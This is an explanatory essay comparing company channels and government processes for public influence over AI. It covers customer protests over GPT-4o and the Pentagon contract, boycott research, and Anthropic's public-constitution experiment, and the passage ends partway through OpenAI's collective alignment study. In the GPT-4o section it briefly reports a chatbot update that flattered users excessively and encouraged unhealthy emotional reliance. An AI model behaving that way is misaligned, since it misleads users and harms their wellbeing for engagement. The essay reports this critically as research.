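# Public Influence over AI Development: Company Channels and Government Processes Compared

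## What public influence over AI means and how to judge it

Public influence over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of people who neither work for an AI developer nor hold public office to change what developers and governments decide about AI. They can put pressure on AI companies as customers and users, and on governments as voters, residents and litigants. Governments can regulate those companies or develop AI themselves. The stakes are highest for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did.

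Private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable AI models above 90% and finds that the most advanced models increasingly come from a small number of organisations. Developers of the strongest systems now withhold more information than they used to, including training code and dataset sizes, so outsiders often learn of a decision only when the product is released.

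In a state programme, a government would own the AI developer or control its work, as the United States government did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Under regulation, the company still chooses what to build within the rules. China has a mixed arrangement in which companies do much of the work, but government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz. In the United States, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for public ownership, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it.

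### Influence as a changed decision

Strictly defined, the public influences a decision when an institution would have decided differently had nobody written, marched, voted or cancelled. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence is always indirect. The best evidence is drafts and internal plans from before the public acted. If those are unavailable, a similar company or town where the public stayed quiet can serve as a comparison. A decision-maker's own statement that it listened is weak evidence, because it is easy to make.

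*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes an unusually well-documented case of public influence. Philadelphia's draft application for money from Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, gave residents a weak advisory role. After a community spokesman threatened a protest against the application, the city gave residents a couple of weeks to review it. They wrote a substitute section that gave them a share of the power. The city sent that section to Washington word for word, so comparing the draft with the final text shows what the residents changed.

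Influence is different from being heard, being represented or being satisfied with the result. An official can read every letter and still proceed as planned. A panel that perfectly mirrors the population can change nothing, while an unrepresentative crowd outside a town hall can change a great deal. A user who wanted a cheaper chatbot and gets one because computing costs fell is satisfied but hasn't influenced anybody, and a campaigner who forces a compromise may have changed the decision and still hate the result.

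The definition misses influence that comes from anticipating the public's reaction. A company that quietly drops a plan because it expects an outcry has yielded to the public, even though the public has not yet acted and may never hear of the plan. Such cases leave few traces, so any count of visible influence probably understates the total for both companies and governments.

### Exit, voice and the ladder

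In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a disappointing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Cancelling a chatbot subscription is exit, while writing to the company or voting against a government is voice. Exit is quick and needs nobody's permission, but it gives the organisation little information. A company that loses 10,000 subscribers in a month knows that something is wrong but has to guess what. People who use voice can state their complaint exactly, but the organisation can ignore it. Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality may leave first and stop complaining.

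Exit gives no influence to people who do not use AI products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in which 51% did not use chatbots. Those people have no subscription to cancel, but an employer or a hospital may still use AI on them. In an earlier Pew survey, *AI in Americans' lives*, a majority said they had little or no control over AI's use in their lives. Leaving a country is even harder than leaving a product, so people who want to influence a government depend almost wholly on voice.

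Arnstein ranked public participation on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the outcome. Most of her examples come from American anti-poverty and housing programmes of the 1960s.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | One of her examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials seat citizens on an advisory committee, then use its name to promote their renewal plans |
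| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | A father whose baby died after a hospital sent it home complains to a local agency, which invites him to child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Residents of Providence object that a white district will get four playgrounds and a black one two; an official answers with a technical lecture on costs |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | An official in New Haven asks 300 residents to raise their hands if they favour a health clinic |
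| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A city puts a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where the established powers keep the majority |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Philadelphia's residents gain five of eleven committee seats and review every plan before it reaches the city council |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven prepares the whole plan and holds eleven of 21 board seats |
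| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A Harlem council with a local board runs a metal foundry and prepares to open supermarkets |

Citizens usually had to demand power to move up this ladder. Arnstein counted about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities that had reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one, angry residents had demanded it. She conceded that the ladder's eight rungs are a simplification, that there might be 150 in reality, and that neither "the powerful" nor "the powerless" are a single bloc.

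Participation on a low rung can still influence a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. During consultation, the residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents' input was advisory, meaning the planners were free to ignore it. Input is binding when the decision-maker has to carry it out. Binding input makes influence far more dependable, but advisory input sometimes has a lot of influence too.

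Many public bodies now use a gentler scale from the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body known as IAP2. IAP2 (2019) sorts participation into five levels by what the organiser promises:

- Inform: the organiser promises to keep people informed, for instance with a fact sheet.
- Consult: it promises to listen and to report how the input influenced the decision. The standard example in U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* is a period for written comments on a draft.
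- Involve: it promises to work with people throughout, so that the options reflect their concerns. A transport agency might hold workshops when it sketches a route, again when it drafts the plan and again before it chooses.
- Collaborate: it promises to build people's advice into the decision as far as possible. An AI example comes from Montréal, where 30 community organisations spent two years helping to set the criteria for retraining an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces.
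- Empower: it promises to implement whatever the public decides, as in a binding referendum.

In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) tested the Montréal model with residents. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the retrained version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The groups did change the model, but residents had no preference in about half of the comparisons, even though this was a research project with no product line or investors to protect.

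The IAP2 scale is weakest at its two ends. Informing people gives them no say, and JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026) describes a proposal, submitted to IAP2 in July 2026, to stop counting it as participation. At the other end, the Fish and Wildlife Service notes that American agencies generally may not delegate their decisions, so they often cannot use the "empower" level. Arnstein had found the same limit in Model Cities, none of which could reach full citizen control because the city council kept final approval.

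### Five questions for any channel

A channel is any way outsiders can affect an institution's decisions. The same five questions apply to channels that look as different as a subscription and a ballot paper.

1. Who may take part? A channel may be open to customers only, to citizens, or to whoever has the time and the internet connection.
2. Which level of decision is open? People may have a say over a chatbot's manners and none over whether its maker builds a stronger one.
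3. Who sets the question? An institution that writes the question can leave out the answers it fears. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats some power over the agenda as a mark of real shared government, in contrast to one-off input such as elections.
4. Must the decision-maker follow the result, or at least answer it? A duty to reply in public is weaker than a duty to obey, but it makes ignoring people more awkward.
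5. What changed? Here the counterfactual test applies, and anything the institution already planned to do does not count.

Suppose a company called Lantern sells a chatbot and plans to let it hold romantic conversations. Lantern asks its subscribers to vote on whether users should have to prove their age first. About 400,000 people vote, 70% of them say yes, and Lantern introduces an age check.

Only subscribers could vote, which left out parents whose children use the free version. Lantern had already decided to build the feature, so the vote was only about who could use it. Lantern also wrote the question and offered two answers, neither of which was "do not build this." The result was advisory, although Lantern had promised to publish its reasons. Still, the vote looks like a success, because 70% asked for an age check and got one.

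Now suppose a lawsuit reveals an internal memo showing that, two months before the vote, Lantern had decided to put an age check on text conversations but not on voice calls. Lantern added the voice check only after thousands of voters complained about the gap. The vote therefore influenced only the voice check, though Lantern would have credited the voters with both checks in its press release.

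### Four levels of decision

Choices about AI fall into four levels. The lowest is how a product behaves, including what a chatbot refuses, how it speaks and whether it flatters. Companies set much of this in model rules, the written principles they train their AI to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The second level is who may use AI for what, for example whether police may use it to identify faces in a crowd. The third is pace, which covers how fast to develop more capable systems and whether to build them at all. The highest is ownership, which covers who controls the developers and who gains from the wealth they create.

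The public may succeed at one level and fail at another, partly because the institution has much more to lose at some levels than at others. A company can soften a chatbot's tone in an update and reverse the change a week later. If it slows development, it may lose its lead over rivals, and giving up ownership means losing the company itself. Different people also make these decisions. A product team can fix a complaint about tone, but it has no authority over the next data centre or the shareholders' claim on profits.

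Public influence over how AI behaves can work against what people want for the pace of its development. If complaints make a chatbot more pleasant, more people will pay for it, and the revenue helps fund the next model. The Pew survey suggests this conflict is real. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. In the 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A company that judged public opinion only by its sales would miss this concern about pace.

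### Whom Americans trust with AI

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and so has a stake in who makes decisions about AI, commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. It published the results in June 2026 as the Anthropic Public Record. About 71% of respondents said the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

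Anthropic sells the technology and chose the survey questions, so the wording could favour it. The 15% is unflattering to the company, which makes a slanted question on trust less likely. The 71% needs more care because Anthropic was promoting its own proposals for regulation when it published the results. The question also combines "development" with "regulation", so someone who wants safety rules and someone who wants a state programme would both say yes. Arnstein criticised attitude surveys more generally. She wrote that poor mothers in the 1960s kept telling interviewers they wanted playgrounds, but most did not know what else was on offer and might have ranked free health insurance higher.

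The gap between companies and the federal government is also less certain than the huge sample suggests. The Pew survey of February 2026, which no AI company ran, found the opposite order. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% for companies to develop and use it responsibly. However, Anthropic's survey was about who should decide, while Pew's was about how well each institution would do its own job. Confidence in the government to regulate AI also partly reflects views of the president. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share without confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

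Later polls do not settle whether the public trusts companies or government more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on an October 2026 University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people. It found that 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interest on data centres, against 59% for the national government. Party politics offers no obvious remedy for this distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one.

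Independent experts are more trusted than AI companies or a government agency wherever pollsters offer them as a choice. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from a Democratic-aligned group, respondents picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI: 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even broader support for outside checks, with 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But the public can't buy from independent experts or vote for them. A company or a government would have to appoint them and decide whether their findings are binding.

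## Customers: switching, boycotts and complaints

Customers can put pressure on an AI company by cancelling, switching to a rival, leaving a bad review or complaining, and the company can see the result the same day. That pressure can change a decision only if four things happen.

First, customers have to notice something they dislike and blame the company for it. They can notice a change in a chatbot's personality but not a plan to train a larger model. Second, they need a rival to switch to. Ipsos' *It's not easy to boycott, even if you want to* reports that 26% of Americans have stopped buying from a company over politics or current events, and that 30% of those people could not find an alternative that suited their values better. Chatbot users have several rivals to choose from, but those who switch after years with the same chatbot leave behind saved conversations and working habits.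 *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier research on how such difficulties in switching weaken customers' bargaining power.

Third, the company must lose enough money or reputation from the departures for its managers to care. Fourth, the managers must decide that giving way would harm the company less than waiting for the anger to pass.

### Revenue at risk

A simple formula gives the money a company stands to lose:

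Revenue at risk = number of customers × share who leave × monthly revenue from each × months they stay away

Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* estimates that consumers worldwide spent $301 million in the ChatGPT app in April 2026. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users early that year, so spending averaged about 33 cents a month per weekly user. Most users pay nothing, while a subscriber might pay $20 a month. OpenAI would lose $20 million a month if a million of those subscribers left, whereas losing a million free users would reduce its advertising revenue but save it the cost of answering them.

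When a business buys AI subscriptions, one buyer decides for thousands of users. Suppose an employer pays $25 a month for each of 10,000 staff. Its purchasing manager controls $250,000 a month, as much as 12,500 individual subscribers paying $20 each, and employees cannot cancel the contract themselves. Governments can be even bigger customers. The Pentagon contract that set off the largest boycott of ChatGPT was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

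### GPT-4o: restored in August, retired in February

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from its release in May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted protests and petitions, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

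Evidence of customer influence is rarely this clear. OpenAI had already publicly withdrawn GPT-4o, and it reversed that decision within days of the protest. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it brought the model back after feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The concession was also easy to make, since OpenAI still had the model and only had to keep running it.

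*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined what the protesters wanted, using 1,482 English-language posts on X with the #Keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business." Lai argues that taking away the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, but the data show only that the language of coercion and rights tended to appear together. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, so the sample may not represent the many users who never posted.

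Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and using a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. By then the protesters wanted more than access. They also objected to changes in how the model behaved and to how OpenAI managed its replacement. In September 2025, for example, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Neither Lai nor Wu had evidence from inside OpenAI, so their work explains the demands better than the company's response.

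On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. A petition to keep GPT-4o reportedly gathered more than 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI retired it on schedule. Developers could still use a version from November 2024 through OpenAI's API, but Wu notes that the company withdrew the later version that ChatGPT users knew.

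The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it appears to be a share of all users, including free users who could not select the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also made the model harder to use by switching some conversations to other models. Still, the February protest was weaker than the one in August. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, and most users had already moved to something else.

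The protesters therefore won six more months with GPT-4o. They may also have influenced its successors. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, but the company had commercial reasons to make its models more likeable even without the protests.

Customers' wishes can also conflict with their safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and it later described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." In November an OpenAI technical staff member who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If OpenAI and roon were right, the customers who successfully defended GPT-4o were defending a product that was bad for some of them.

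### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

The next large protest was about how a customer of OpenAI might use its models. On Friday 27 February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread across Reddit and X, and a campaign named QuitGPT organised a boycott. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, some people also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting President Trump.

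The best-known figure, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app from Friday to Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews of the app rose 775% that Saturday. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51%, and the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

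A rise of 295% means nearly four times as many uninstalls on Saturday as on Friday, but we can't calculate from it how many people left, because Sensor Tower gave no figure for a normal day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using ChatGPT in a web browser. Usage is a better measure. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that may be the normal weekend dip, and the number was only 2% lower than in the previous week.

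Claude's rise looked dramatic partly because Claude was small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Claude was also climbing Apple's app rankings before the boycott. It ranked 124th on 28 January and 42nd shortly before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. After the advertisements, Claude entered the top ten and stayed there.

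About a week after the deal, QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants. This total combined people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott (FOX 13 News, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026). Even if all of them had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The possible cost to OpenAI depends on how many of the 2.5 million paid and how long they stayed away. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief for May, reports that about a quarter of Americans who have stopped using AI apps return each month. At that rate, the average absence is four months. The table applies the formula to all 2.5 million, so it errs toward overstating the boycott's effect.

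| Assumption about the 2.5 million | Loss per month | Loss over four months |
|---|---|---|
| Each spent the average of 33 cents a month | $0.8 million | $3.3 million |
| One in twenty paid $20 a month | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| All paid $20 a month | $50 million | $200 million |

The loss reaches the maximum value of the Pentagon contract only under the last and least likely assumption. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* similarly calls the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business."

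ChatGPT did not win back its share of the American market in the next two months, but it had been losing share for over a year. Fortune (2026) reported a fall from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, or about two percentage points a month without a boycott. The share was 42% in February 2026. According to the April issue of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), it was 38.7% in March and 38.1% in April. The boycott may therefore explain about one percentage point of the March decline. Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, which is more than ChatGPT lost, so Claude must have attracted other people as well.

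ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for a while, up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Futurism. Part of that increase could reflect the larger number of people who had the app. Worldwide, ChatGPT kept growing even as its market share shrank. The American Bazaar, citing Sensor Tower's 2026 report on AI, puts ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users and Claude at 245 million.

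On Monday 2 March, three days after its deal with the Department of War, OpenAI published additional contract wording. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both versions. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The addition bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, such as location histories. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

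Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about how much this achieved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it was a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but did nothing about autonomous weapons. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" because the government interprets those laws in its own way. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the government calls incidental. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions. OpenAI had published only excerpts of the contract, and some of its staff wanted independent lawyers to read all of it.

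**Did customers cause the change?** Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached a Pentagon official to rework the contract after a widespread backlash. Given the two texts and that sequence of events, public criticism very likely changed the wording. But customers were only some of the critics. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes an open letter supporting Anthropic that many OpenAI employees signed, and an OpenAI researcher's public objection, which drew nearly 500,000 views. A senior researcher is harder to replace than a $20 subscriber, and staff have influenced AI companies before. In 2018, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested.

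OpenAI also had its own reasons to amend the contract. It had already told the public that it would not permit mass domestic surveillance, and critics were pointing out that the contract did not quite prohibit it. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy." The Pentagon also wanted to show that it had no plans to spy on Americans, so neither side gave up much by agreeing to the clause. Lost revenue is the weakest explanation, because OpenAI amended the contract before it could have known whether the departures would last. The uninstalls and bad reviews probably mattered mainly as bad publicity.

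### When boycotts win

Research on older boycotts also suggests that publicity matters more than lost sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) covers boycotts of large American companies between 1990 and 2005. According to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of 144 companies (37%) made concessions. Media attention made a concession more likely, especially if the company's reputation had recently declined. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference.

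Other estimates are lower. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, put the success rate of prominent boycotts at a quarter or more. Kellogg Insight reports that in later research, companies gave in to about 22% of 210 boycotts. The rates are not strictly comparable, since the first counts companies and the last counts boycotts. King's samples include only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Many others get no coverage, so the overall success rate is probably lower.

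Publicity about a boycott can hurt a company by lowering its share price. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that companies' share prices fell by half a percent on average when a boycott began, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in March 2026, but it was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public later that year, which gave it a reason to care what investors thought.

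*Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that King also found media attention to be a better predictor of success than the number of petition signatures. The two OpenAI cases fit that finding. The petition for GPT-4o failed, while a boycott that probably cost OpenAI little money but got heavy news coverage for a week came just before a concession.

Some evidence supports managers who would rather wait. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) describes research on more than 500 firms between 2018 and 2020. After news reports of bad corporate behaviour, the firms often lost less than one store visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In some places new shoppers replaced the boycotters. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* reports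 that when the food company Goya was boycotted over a political dispute, extra purchases by supporters outweighed the lost sales. AI companies may be more exposed than shops, because customers can switch by downloading a rival chatbot. Claude was still gaining market share in April, two months after the boycott began.

Companies can also answer a boycott without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets publicized their good works more afterwards, particularly when the boycott drew a lot of media attention. Such publicity does not address the complaint. OpenAI went further by changing the text of a contract.

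A large customer can even forbid its supplier to give in to a boycott. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI, describes a government contract that prevents the technology companies involved from halting their services because of boycott pressure. Other customers can still embarrass a company that has signed such a clause, but they can't get it to stop providing the service.

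### What customers cannot reach

People who don't use AI products can't boycott them, and Apptopia's phone data for April 2026 indicate that 40% of people had never used an AI app. Customers sometimes act on behalf of others. QuitGPT's supporters, for example, objected to surveillance that would affect users and non-users alike. But non-users then depend on customers to take up their concerns.

Customers who spend more have more influence. Businesses and governments buy in bulk, subscribers pay a little, and most users pay nothing. The heaviest users of AI apps, about 8.5% of the people in Apptopia's data, almost never stop using them. Their threats to leave may therefore have little effect, even though they are the customers companies least want to lose. But they have a strong reason to complain, and in August 2025 OpenAI listened to paying subscribers who wanted to stay.

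Customers have the least influence over the pace of development. Somebody who switches from ChatGPT to Claude or Google's Gemini moves money from one company building more powerful AI to another. Consumers spent $76 million on Claude in April 2026, and that money can help pay for Anthropic's next model. During the boycott's first full month, the American market for chatbot apps grew by 5%. A boycott of this kind affects which company builds transformative AI, and perhaps on what terms, but doesn't slow the industry.

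Customers who want slower development would have to give up the best products, and most do not want to. People notice when a chatbot gives better answers, but a safer pace would benefit everyone, including those who kept buying, so each customer has little reason to boycott alone. The GPT-4o protesters resisted a newer model because they wanted to keep a product they liked, and they were not asking OpenAI to stop building new ones. European shoppers helped push genetically modified food out of supermarkets, but the shops could sell them nearly the same food without genetically modified ingredients.

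Direct appeals to slow AI development have done no better. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work towards human-level AI until safety rules were in place. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* notes that the press covered the strike but reported no dialogue with the company.

### Customers abroad

Defenders of the market can reply that voting leaves out even more people than buying does. ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion monthly users, over three times the population of the United States, so most of them must live abroad. They cannot vote out the American government that regulates OpenAI and buys from it, but they can cancel their subscriptions. Some apparently switched to Claude during the QuitGPT boycott, when it also topped the app charts in several countries outside the United States, according to Tech Digest.

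The option also matters to people whose government gives them no real vote. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes Chinese users who lost access to AI companions while new national rules were coming into force. They organised boycotts, left bad reviews and urged one another to keep withholding support. They evidently did not think leaving was enough, because they also took their case to regulators and courts, arguing that the company had violated their consumer rights. The study does not establish whether any of this changed a decision.

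Foreign customers are also in a weak position when a company decides whom to protect. OpenAI's amended contract forbids domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Germans who cancelled ChatGPT that weekend may have helped to win this safeguard, but it does not cover them.

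## Surveys and votes that AI companies run

Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked people directly how their technology should behave, through surveys, votes or group discussions. These exercises can include people who are not customers and can produce wording precise enough to go into a model's rules. But the company chooses the participants and the question, and decides what to do with the answers.

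### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic let about 1,000 Americans write the rules for an experimental chatbot. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that was testing ways for the public to shape AI development. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step from recruiting the participants to training the model.

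A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic categories. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, since an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded the people who knew least about a technology that may still affect them.

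Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and submit their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them inspired by principles Anthropic already used. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced repetition and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

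The researchers then removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything they could not achieve by changing a constitution, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.

To choose among the 275, they had to decide what counted as public agreement. Polis places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike sit close together. It then divides the map into clusters, which in this case produced two opinion groups. Each statement receives a score for "group-aware consensus", found by multiplying its estimated support in the groups:

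Group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A contains 80% of participants and group B 20%. A rule supported by everyone in A and half of B has 90% support overall but scores only 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The second rule ranks higher even though fewer people support it, because a small group can pull down the score of a rule it dislikes.

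Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of about 0.72. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and the training to work without adjustment, but they concede that there was no correct number. They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

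Participants agreed more than one might expect. The typical statement divided them about as much as a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% would. But a method that rewards broad agreement also drops the most disputed statements, so in practice the company decides how a chatbot should handle those disputes.

### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to train one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. During training, an AI model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution, and those choices steer the chatbot's later behaviour. The two models were otherwise the same, so any consistent difference between them should come from their constitutions.

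| Test | Model with public rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which come from chess. A higher score means winning more head-to-head comparisons, and a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of the time. The gap in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant. Letting the public write the rules therefore reduced the model's ability little or not at all.

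The public's model was also less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, including age, religion and disability. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

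On a test built from opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans, and this held for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the demand for impartiality made the model decline more political questions, and a refusal does not resemble a typical American's answer. People evidently did not want a chatbot that shared their opinions, so a company that trained its model to imitate the average survey response would have misread what they wanted.

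The experiment could not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution. The human raters came from a separate recruitment platform, so their scores do not measure whether the people who wrote the rules liked the result.

Anthropic trained the experimental model on whichever statements scored highest, so the public's input was close to binding for that model but advisory for the company's products. Anthropic did not sell the experimental model, but it added one of the model's principles to Claude 3, released in March 2024. The Claude 3 model card cites Collective Constitutional AI as the source of the principle, which encourages respect for disability rights.

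There is good evidence that the public influenced Anthropic's constitution, but the change was small. The earlier constitution discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility. The public asked for that focus, and Anthropic then added a principle and credited the public for it. Roughly half of the public's ideas were not already in Anthropic's constitution, but the model card credits the public with only one principle.

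Anthropic wrote its next constitution more conventionally. Its staff, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell, drafted the long document that the company published in January 2026 and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. The new text relies less on one-line principles and more on explaining the character Claude should have. That makes it harder to assemble from statements that 1,000 people have voted on, although the public could still vote on particular disputes within it.

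### OpenAI asks what people prefer

OpenAI began by paying outsiders to design methods for gathering public input. Its Democratic Inputs programme, announced in May 2023, gave $100,000 each to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports their findings. One team found guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. Several teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day.

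OpenAI concluded from that last finding that a process should identify values people rarely change and run often enough to detect when they do. This is a more useful lesson than treating unstable opinions as a reason to ignore a survey, which is how a company could misuse the finding. The grants did not directly change any rules, but they led OpenAI to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for using public input.

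That team produced the study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. The study had four steps:

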